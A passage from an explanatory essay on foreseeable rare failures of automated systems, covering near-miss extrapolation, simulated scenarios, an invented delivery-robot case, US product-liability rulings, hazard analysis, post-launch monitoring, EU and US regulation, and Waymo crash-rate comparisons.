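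Researchers collect all the near misses below some threshold and fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to them. With a threshold of two seconds, the chance that a near miss is severe enough to be a crash is

P(crash | near miss) = (1 + 2ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how quickly severe near misses become rarer, and the shape ξ describes how the curve behaves at its far end. The result is very sensitive to the shape. Suppose a junction has 10,000 near misses a year and σ is 0.3 seconds:

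| Shape (ξ) | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 12.7 |
| −0.05 | 3.0 |
| −0.1 | 0.17 |

A junction with too few near misses may be unable to distinguish between these shapes, although the highest prediction is 75 times the lowest.

Hierarchical models can help by pooling data from several roads. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) combines a hierarchical model with extreme value theory and sensor data from Waymo's cars. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), the 2024 paper estimated crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and a 2026 extension added near misses with roadside structures.

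The near misses can also come from a simulation, which would let a city test a junction before building it. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated the morning rush hour at five junctions in Leeds, England. They used two driver models, one that followed fixed rules and one trained by machine learning on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They extrapolated from each model's near misses to predict crash frequency, then compared the predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023.

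Near misses in the machine-learning simulation gave crash rates in line with the real ones, while near misses in the rule-based simulation gave no meaningful prediction. Counting crashes in the machine-learning simulation also worked poorly. Liu and colleagues had expected this, because even the largest driving datasets contain very few crashes for a model to learn from. The near-miss result is promising, but it covers five junctions of one type. Three years of crashes at a single junction also give a wide confidence interval, so matching the police records was not a very demanding test.

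Extreme value theory works for crashes that are more severe versions of near misses in the data. Near misses at working signals are little help in predicting what will happen when all the signals are dark, because drivers then behave differently. An assessor could instead apply the theory to the environment, for example by fitting the curve to the sizes of past power cuts to estimate how often one will affect half the city. That estimate would be just as sensitive to the curve's shape, and it would rest on fewer data points, because a grid operator records far fewer power cuts than a busy junction has near misses.

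### Generated driving scenarios

Engineers can also use software to generate rare situations and test the system on them in simulation. Hodge and colleagues built a framework that does this with language models small enough to run on a laptop. One model generates a scenario from the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings, and a second model critiques it. The framework then runs the revised scenario in a simulator and measures the result. If the scenario is an edge case, the framework generates similar ones. Otherwise, it generates a different kind of scenario. Hodge and colleagues report that their framework finds more edge cases and hazards than the methods they compared it with.

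This is a good way to discover situations that nobody had listed. But because the search concentrates on trouble, the share of generated scenarios that end in failure doesn't predict the share of real trips that will. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often the generator produces each situation:

weight = real frequency of the situation ÷ its frequency in the simulation

Suppose half of 1,000 simulated crossings have a dark signal, and the car fails at five of those 500 and at none of the others. The raw failure rate is 0.5 percent. If only 1 in 10,000 real crossings has a dark signal, each failure gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, and the corrected rate is one failure per million crossings. The failure rate at dark signals, 1 in 100, came from the simulation, but the real frequency of dark signals had to come from an outage log. When a language model writes scenarios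 freely, engineers usually don't know the probability of each one, so they can't calculate the weights. They have to sort the scenarios into categories and find the real frequency of each category elsewhere.

The simulated failure rate may also be wrong, because a simulator can produce convincing camera images without reproducing how often a car would crash. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviews research on how closely simulations match reality. It counts 107 studies that compared sensor or perception data, but only 34 that reported safety outcomes. Another 23 reported no measure at all.

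### An invented deployment

After a successful six-month pilot, a company plans to run 60 delivery robots in a town for five years. When a pedestrian signal is out, a robot stops on the curb ramp and asks a remote assistant whether to cross. If it stays there for more than two minutes, it can trap a wheelchair user in the road.

The assessor starts with single faults. From the planned routes and the town's maintenance log, which shows how long each signal was out of order, the assessor estimates 100 encounters a year. Of these, 40 are at an old junction that is the only way into a housing estate. The estate receives 5 percent of the 200,000 yearly deliveries, so about 1 in 250 of its deliveries involves an encounter, compared with about 1 in 3,200 elsewhere. On a test course with an assistant free to answer, robots blocked the ramp for more than two minutes in 2 percent of trials. At that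 rate, robots would block a ramp for that long about twice a year in the whole town and less than once a year at the old junction, so the concentration of encounters there probably wouldn't change the design.

The grid operator's log lists only three town-wide power cuts in 30 years, but one would affect all 60 robots. In a simulation of the planned routes, they all reach a dark signal within ten minutes of a power cut, so six requests arrive per minute. The company has one assistant, who can answer one request per minute, so about 57 of the 60 robots would wait more than two minutes.

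| | Single faults | Town-wide power cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the frequency | Maintenance log | Grid operator's log |
| Average encounters per year | 100 | 6 |
| Pattern | Separate | 60 at once, about every ten years |
| Share that block a ramp | 2% | About 95% |
| Average blocked ramps per year | 2 | 5.7 |

Power cuts account for 6 percent of the encounters but about three-quarters of the blocked ramps. There was a 95 percent chance that no power cut would happen during the pilot, so its good results are no evidence against this forecast. The chance of at least one power cut over the five years is estimated at 39 percent, but the estimate is based on only three recorded power cuts, so anything from 10 to 77 percent is plausible.

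The company could hire more assistants, but whether they would be worth the cost depends on how often the power fails, which nobody knows well. It would do better to program the robots to wait on the sidewalk beside the ramp. That would work however often the power fails, and it would also help at the old junction.

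## Foreseeable cases and who must deal with them

The invented robot company could plan for power cuts because its assessor asked the grid operator for 30 years of records. Suppose nobody had asked, and a power cut in the second year left 57 robots blocking curb ramps. The company could truthfully say that neither its training data nor its pilot contained a power cut. Critics would reply that it should have known anyway, and their argument rests on three premises:

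- An assessor can discover a lasting feature of the deployment environment before launch by looking for it.
- Someone in the deployment chain is able to look. The chain includes the developer, the buyer and the organization that runs the system each day.
- Looking, and acting on the result, costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

If all three premises hold, a case's rarity in the training data may explain the failure but doesn't excuse it. Without the premise about cost, designers would have to look for every possible case.

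### What was knowable before launch

Almost any failure seems predictable afterwards. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure historical conflict and rate how likely each possible outcome had been. He told some of them that a particular outcome had happened, and they rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. An investigator who has read about the blocked ramps will have the same trouble judging how foreseeable they were.

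A fairer test of whether a failure was foreseeable uses only evidence that existed beforehand. By that test, Universal Credit's payday problem was clearly foreseeable, because the 2018 calendar was known decades earlier. So was the Tempe crash, because Uber was already training its operators for people crossing outside crosswalks. There were also warnings before the San Francisco power cut. Smith recalls that a federal advisory committee recommended emergency transport planning in late 2024, and that he and a colleague had called for plans that accounted for remote assistants being overwhelmed. No comparable warning has come to light for the Cruise collision.

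An old warning is weak evidence that a failure was foreseeable if people also warned about hundreds of things that never happened. A stricter test would be to give an outsider the pre-launch documents for several systems, without revealing which ones failed, and ask for a ranked list of likely problems for each. The designers should probably have dealt with a failure that ranked fifth out of 200, but one that ranked 150th seems foreseeable mostly because we know it happened.

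### The endless list and the cost of looking

An assessor who tries to imagine every case individually will never finish, because a dark traffic signal can coincide with rain, a cyclist or a parade. A town's lasting features are much easier to list, because it has one power grid, a few schools and a few large employers, and each accounts for many cases. For example, an assessor who asks what a power cut would do can identify dark signals, dead chargers and busy phone lines together.

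The assessor still has to decide how much effort each feature deserves. US negligence law has a well-known rule for this, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is due if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Averaging the probability causes the same problem as averaging exposure. The probability is small for the average Universal Credit claimant but close to one for someone whose payday falls on the boundary between two assessment periods.

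The rule also counts losses no matter who suffers them. The department's lowest estimate for changing the Universal Credit software was £7.35 million. If only 17,000 of the "possibly 85,000" affected claimants lost £484 a year, their losses came to £8.2 million a year, so the change would have prevented more in losses than it cost within twelve months. But the department would have had to pay for a change that saved claimants money, so it had no budgetary reason to act.

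### Two lawsuits about car crashes

American courts argued over a similar question in the 1960s, when car makers said they had no duty to design for collisions. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of Roy Evans, who died after another car struck his Chevrolet station wagon from the side. The station wagon had an X-shaped frame without side rails, and his widow argued that rails would have protected him better.

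The court ruled for General Motors by two votes to one. It held that "the intended purpose of an automobile does not include its participation in collisions," even if the manufacturer can foresee them. The majority noted that General Motors also knew people sometimes drive into water, but nobody expected it to fit cars with pontoons. They said it was up to legislators to require cars that are safe in collisions.

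Judge Kiley dissented. More than 45,000 people a year were dying on the roads, and he thought manufacturers owed buyers reasonable protection against accidents that were "expected and foreseeable yet unavoidable by the purchaser despite careful use." He also thought a court should not refuse to hear the case just because Congress might one day set adequate standards.

Two years later, another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, agreed with him in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). A head-on crash had driven the steering shaft of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. The court called collisions "statistically inevitable" and held that a manufacturer must take into account the environment in which its product is used. It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are involved at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone.

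The two courts were in effect measuring exposure in different units. Suppose a car makes 10,000 trips in its life and has a 50 percent chance of at least one such accident over that time. The chance on any one trip is then only about 1 in 14,000, so the accident looks rare when measured per trip but likely enough to plan for when measured over the car's life.

The *Larsen* rule prevailed. In *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), the Seventh Circuit overruled its own *Evans* rule, which it described as "in a distinct minority". The case concerned a truck driver who died after his fuel tank ruptured and burned.

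*Larsen* doesn't require manufacturers to prevent every injury. The court said that they are not insurers and need not build a car that floats. It sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the Corvair's design was negligent. In 1974, the Fourth Circuit limited the duty to unreasonable risks and ruled for Volkswagen in a case about a microbus whose front seats were close to the front wall to leave room for cargo. *Wooten v. White Trucks* describes that decision as an attempt to avoid both *Evans* and a world where the only approved car resembles "a $100,000 amphibious tank."

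These rulings concern injuries from products, so they don't bind a British benefits office, but their reasoning applies quite well to one. A designer who knows that a situation will inevitably arise during a system's life can't dismiss it by saying the system wasn't meant for it.

### When somebody else controls the cause

General Motors didn't control the drivers who hit its cars, and Waymo doesn't run San Francisco's power grid. Companies can fairly object to being blamed for a city's old equipment, but the organization that controls the cause of a problem is often not the one that controls the response to it.

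| Feature | Who knows about it | Who can change it | Who can change the system's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts | Grid operator | Grid operator | Fleet operator |
| School-bus stops | School district | School district | Developer |
| Blood tests at 4 a.m. | Nurses | Hospital | Developer and hospital |
| Early paydays | Payroll staff | Employers | Benefits agency |

In every row, someone could prepare the system without changing the cause of the failure. The harder problem is that the people who know about a feature may have no say over the system. Smith describes local officials as among the best informed and least empowered people in automated driving.

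The organization that decides to use the system in a particular place should therefore have the duty to look for problems there, because it knows the place and can refuse to launch. A developer that sells the same model to 500 hospitals can't study every laboratory's timetable, but it can tell each hospital which routines the model depends on so that the hospital knows what to check. If a hospital then skips the check, it is mostly responsible for the result.

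### Finding cases nobody has listed

The engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method of searching for hazards. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what, including the information each controller gets back. They then ask how each control action could lead to a loss and why that might happen.

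For the invented robots, one loop consists of a remote assistant, a robot, the instruction to cross and the camera picture that the robot sends back. The loss to prevent is an injury to someone on the street. STPA considers four ways in which an instruction can be unsafe:

| The instruction to cross | What the robot does | What in the town could cause this |
|---|---|---|
| Never comes | Stays on the ramp | A power cut makes all 60 robots ask at once |
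| Comes when a car is approaching | Drives into traffic | A delivery van parks in front of the camera's view every morning |
| Comes too late | Crosses after the gap has closed | Crowds leaving the stadium slow the mobile network |
| Stops applying too soon | Halts in the road | Half the crossing has no mobile signal |

An analyst can fill in the first two columns from the diagram alone, but the last column requires local knowledge. STPA also doesn't provide frequencies, so each listed cause still needs an exposure estimate from records.

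Interviews can supply the local knowledge. It is better to ask people what they already fix by hand, or who comes back every month with the same problem, than to ask them to predict failures, which tends to produce dramatic guesses. The clinic nurses in Thailand could have described the poor light before anyone installed the software.

A calculation from wildlife surveys gives a rough idea of how much the interviews have missed. Suppose a nurse lists 20 ways in which a screening day goes wrong, a receptionist separately lists 15, and 10 problems are on both lists. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is

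20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they have named 25 cases, which leaves about five unnamed. But colleagues tend to notice the same things, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Interviewing a patient or someone with a very different job would help.

Some problems appear only when several organizations are under strain together. A fleet operator can test its assistants and a city can test its dispatchers, but neither test shows what happens when the dispatchers call a company whose assistants are already overwhelmed. In a joint exercise, the organizers could switch off the signals in a few blocks at night, send in 50 cars and have dispatchers report several of them as blocking a fire engine. They would time each call and each car. They should make the surge larger than any the staff have handled, since an exercise at ordinary volume would only confirm that the usual arrangements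 work.

### Watching for trouble after launch

No search finds everything, so operators also need thresholds that trigger a response. Suppose a company expects two blocked ramps a month and investigates any month with six or more. If blockages are independent, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every five years. If the true rate triples to six a month, there is a 55 percent chance of triggering an investigation in the first month.

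A monthly total can't detect concentration, so an agency that wrongly flags 2,000 of its 100,000 claimants every month needs a second alarm. If the flags fell at random, the expected number of people wrongly flagged three months in a row would be

100,000 × 0.02³ = 0.8

An alarm set at ten such people would almost never go off by chance. If the same 2,000 people were always flagged, the alarm would go off in the third month. The agency has to know which flags were wrong, so it needs appeals or random checks that produce answers quickly.

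Expanding in stages limits the damage from failures while operators gather evidence. Each stage has to last longer than errors take to come to light, and HMRC's slow start to its Child Benefit checks was too short for that. Each stage should also add new kinds of places, because a second year in the same downtown teaches an operator little about a village without sidewalks. Stages are a poor way to learn about power cuts, since most will end without one. An operator could require a power-cut exercise with the larger number of cars before each increase in fleet size.

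Incident reports let other operators and regulators learn from a failure, but the totals are hard to interpret without knowing how much the systems were used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that monthly automated-vehicle incidents rose very slightly between 2014 and 2025, while incidents per million miles fell over the four years with mileage data. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the rate was probably too high because the paper divided incidents from several jurisdictions by miles from California alone.

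The forms can mislead too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found 791 crashes in the US federal data in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which only the other party did. The difference arose because operators tow any automated car that can't resume driving by itself, even one with little damage, and not because the automated cars were crashing harder. Counting tows would therefore exaggerate how severe their crashes were.

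### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The main safety duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide who gets public benefits and many AI components of medical devices. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to analyze the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks of using a system as intended, and to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. Article 10 requires data that reflect the place and setting where the system will be used, to the extent its purpose requires. The Act's approach to foreseeability is much closer to *Larsen* than to *Evans*.

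Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| What happens | Date |
|---|---|
| Guidance on monitoring plans is due | September 2, 2027 |
| Duties begin for listed uses, such as benefit decisions | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
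| Systems for public authorities that predate the duties must comply | August 2, 2030 |

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published when the briefing was updated in October 2026.

Other systems already on the market, and later copies of the same models, are exempt until their design changes significantly. A change in where a system is used doesn't count. A hospital could apparently install an unchanged older model on a ward with very different patients and keep the exemption, even though the new ward may be what makes the model fail.

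Article 72 requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout a system's life, according to the text on the legal website Springlex (2024). It is unclear when this monitoring duty starts. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats it as binding since August 2, 2026 for AI in certain regulated products, because the postponement covered a different chapter. But the postponed chapter contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to monitor yet.

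The Act also has gaps. It mostly leaves out cars, because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle laws that are supposed to adopt similar requirements. A fixed calculation like Robodebt's would probably not count as AI, since the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, though a learned model that did the same job would be covered.

The United States has no single equivalent. Car makers have traditionally certified their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. A standing order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that the insurance institute concluded federal monitoring is inadequate for a large-scale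 expansion.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but some software that advises doctors falls outside its authority. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days. This works poorly when software fails to give a warning, because staff may not connect the death with the software. In December 2024, the FDA finalized guidance on how manufacturers can get advance authorization for planned changes to an AI device, including adjustments for a particular hospital. This makes it easier to adjust a device for a hospital, but someone still has to notice that the hospital needs it.

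### Whether a safer system should wait

The strongest reply to this is that waiting leads to more deaths. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If a system is safer on average, delaying it to search for rare cases leaves people with the more dangerous alternative.

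The best recent evidence for this is the insurance institute's independent comparison of July 2026, which found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If that difference held everywhere, moving a million miles from human drivers to Waymo would prevent about 2.8 such crashes, and holding back 10 million Waymo miles to fix a rare fault would allow about 28 more crashes. These estimates assume that the taxi trips replace human driving, but some may replace bus rides or involve driving extra miles without passengers.

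Companies report even minor scrapes to the federal government, but human drivers usually don't call the police about them, so the researchers had to make the two sets of crashes comparable. The study, *Rise of the machines*, describes how coders read each crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. According to Carrier Management (2026), 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard, including 89 that involved Waymo. Of those, 64 happened without a human driver on board. Collision Repair Mag reports that the researchers compared these with 900,509 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places, excluding freeways.

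Results varied widely by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or fewer would change the Austin result greatly.

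Companies write the crash narratives and leave things out. When *Where ADS Crashes Differ* had a language model make similar judgments, the model rated 240 of 512 crashes as not worth reporting even though the company had named a police agency on the form. In 237 of those 240, the narrative did not mention the police. The institute's human coders may have missed such cases too. If they missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, Waymo's true rate would be 2.56, still 37 percent below the rate for human drivers.

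Waymo also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, partly because some of its cars had no one inside who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers, and that this explained about 42 percent of the gap between automated and human crashes in how often someone was hurt.

These limits probably don't reverse the overall result, so the average benefit is a serious argument. That argument is weaker when the harm falls on one group. For example, a fleet might cut a town's traffic injuries from 100 a year to 40, but fail to recognize the town's 50 wheelchair users who travel backward. If injuries among them rose from one every ten years to two a year, each would face a 4 percent risk of injury every year, 20 times as high as before, while almost everyone else became safer.

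If a fix takes six months, delaying the whole launch would allow 30 injuries that the fleet could have prevented, while launching with the fault would cause about one more injury in the small group. On totals alone, the company should launch. But if the 50 people mostly use streets that carry 5 percent of the traffic, the company could launch everywhere else. That would prevent one or two fewer injuries than a full launch and spare the group most of the added risk. The company would need to know where these people travel, though, and they may reasonably not want to share that.

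Average benefit is therefore a good reason to launch a system before every rare case has a solution, but it hardly justifies leaving a known fault in place when a restriction or repair would preserve most of that benefit. The argument is also more convincing when the people at risk share in the gains. A night-shift road worker is safer on the drive home if other cars crash less, whereas a family that loses its welfare benefits by mistake gets almost nothing from the government's savings.

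### Choosing a remedy

To stop the robots from blocking curb ramps during a power cut, the company could change the robots, the signals or the conditions under which it operates.

| Remedy | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system | Robots wait beside the ramp | Works however often the power fails | Needs testing for new side effects |
| Change the environment | The town fits backup batteries to its signals | Also helps drivers and pedestrians | Needs public money and may take years |
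| Change the operating limits | Service stops when the power fails | Quick to adopt | Robots already on the street still need a safe place to stop |

Changing the system is usually the best choice when one safe behavior covers many causes. For example, waiting beside the ramp also helps when a robot loses its mobile connection. Improving the environment makes more sense when people already suffer from the same problem without robots, but it also raises the question of who pays. Smith argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidizing automated vehicles, because they deal with the stopped cars.

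Tighter operating limits are useful until a better remedy is ready, but they can move the burden onto the people the system was failing. If the company stopped delivering to the housing estate behind the old junction, its robots would no longer block that ramp, but the residents would lose the service.

A written limit also has to match how people behave. At a hearing on June 30, 2026, a lawyer for several unions alleged that Waymo routinely carries children traveling alone, which its permit doesn't allow (California Public Utilities Commission, *Reporters' Transcript*, 2026). The hearing did not determine whether this is true. If it is, parents will keep sending children on such rides because of their working hours, even though the permit doesn't allow it. Waymo would then have to check who gets into its cars, or the Commission would have to approve safety rules for children in driverless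 cars, as it has for some services with human drivers.
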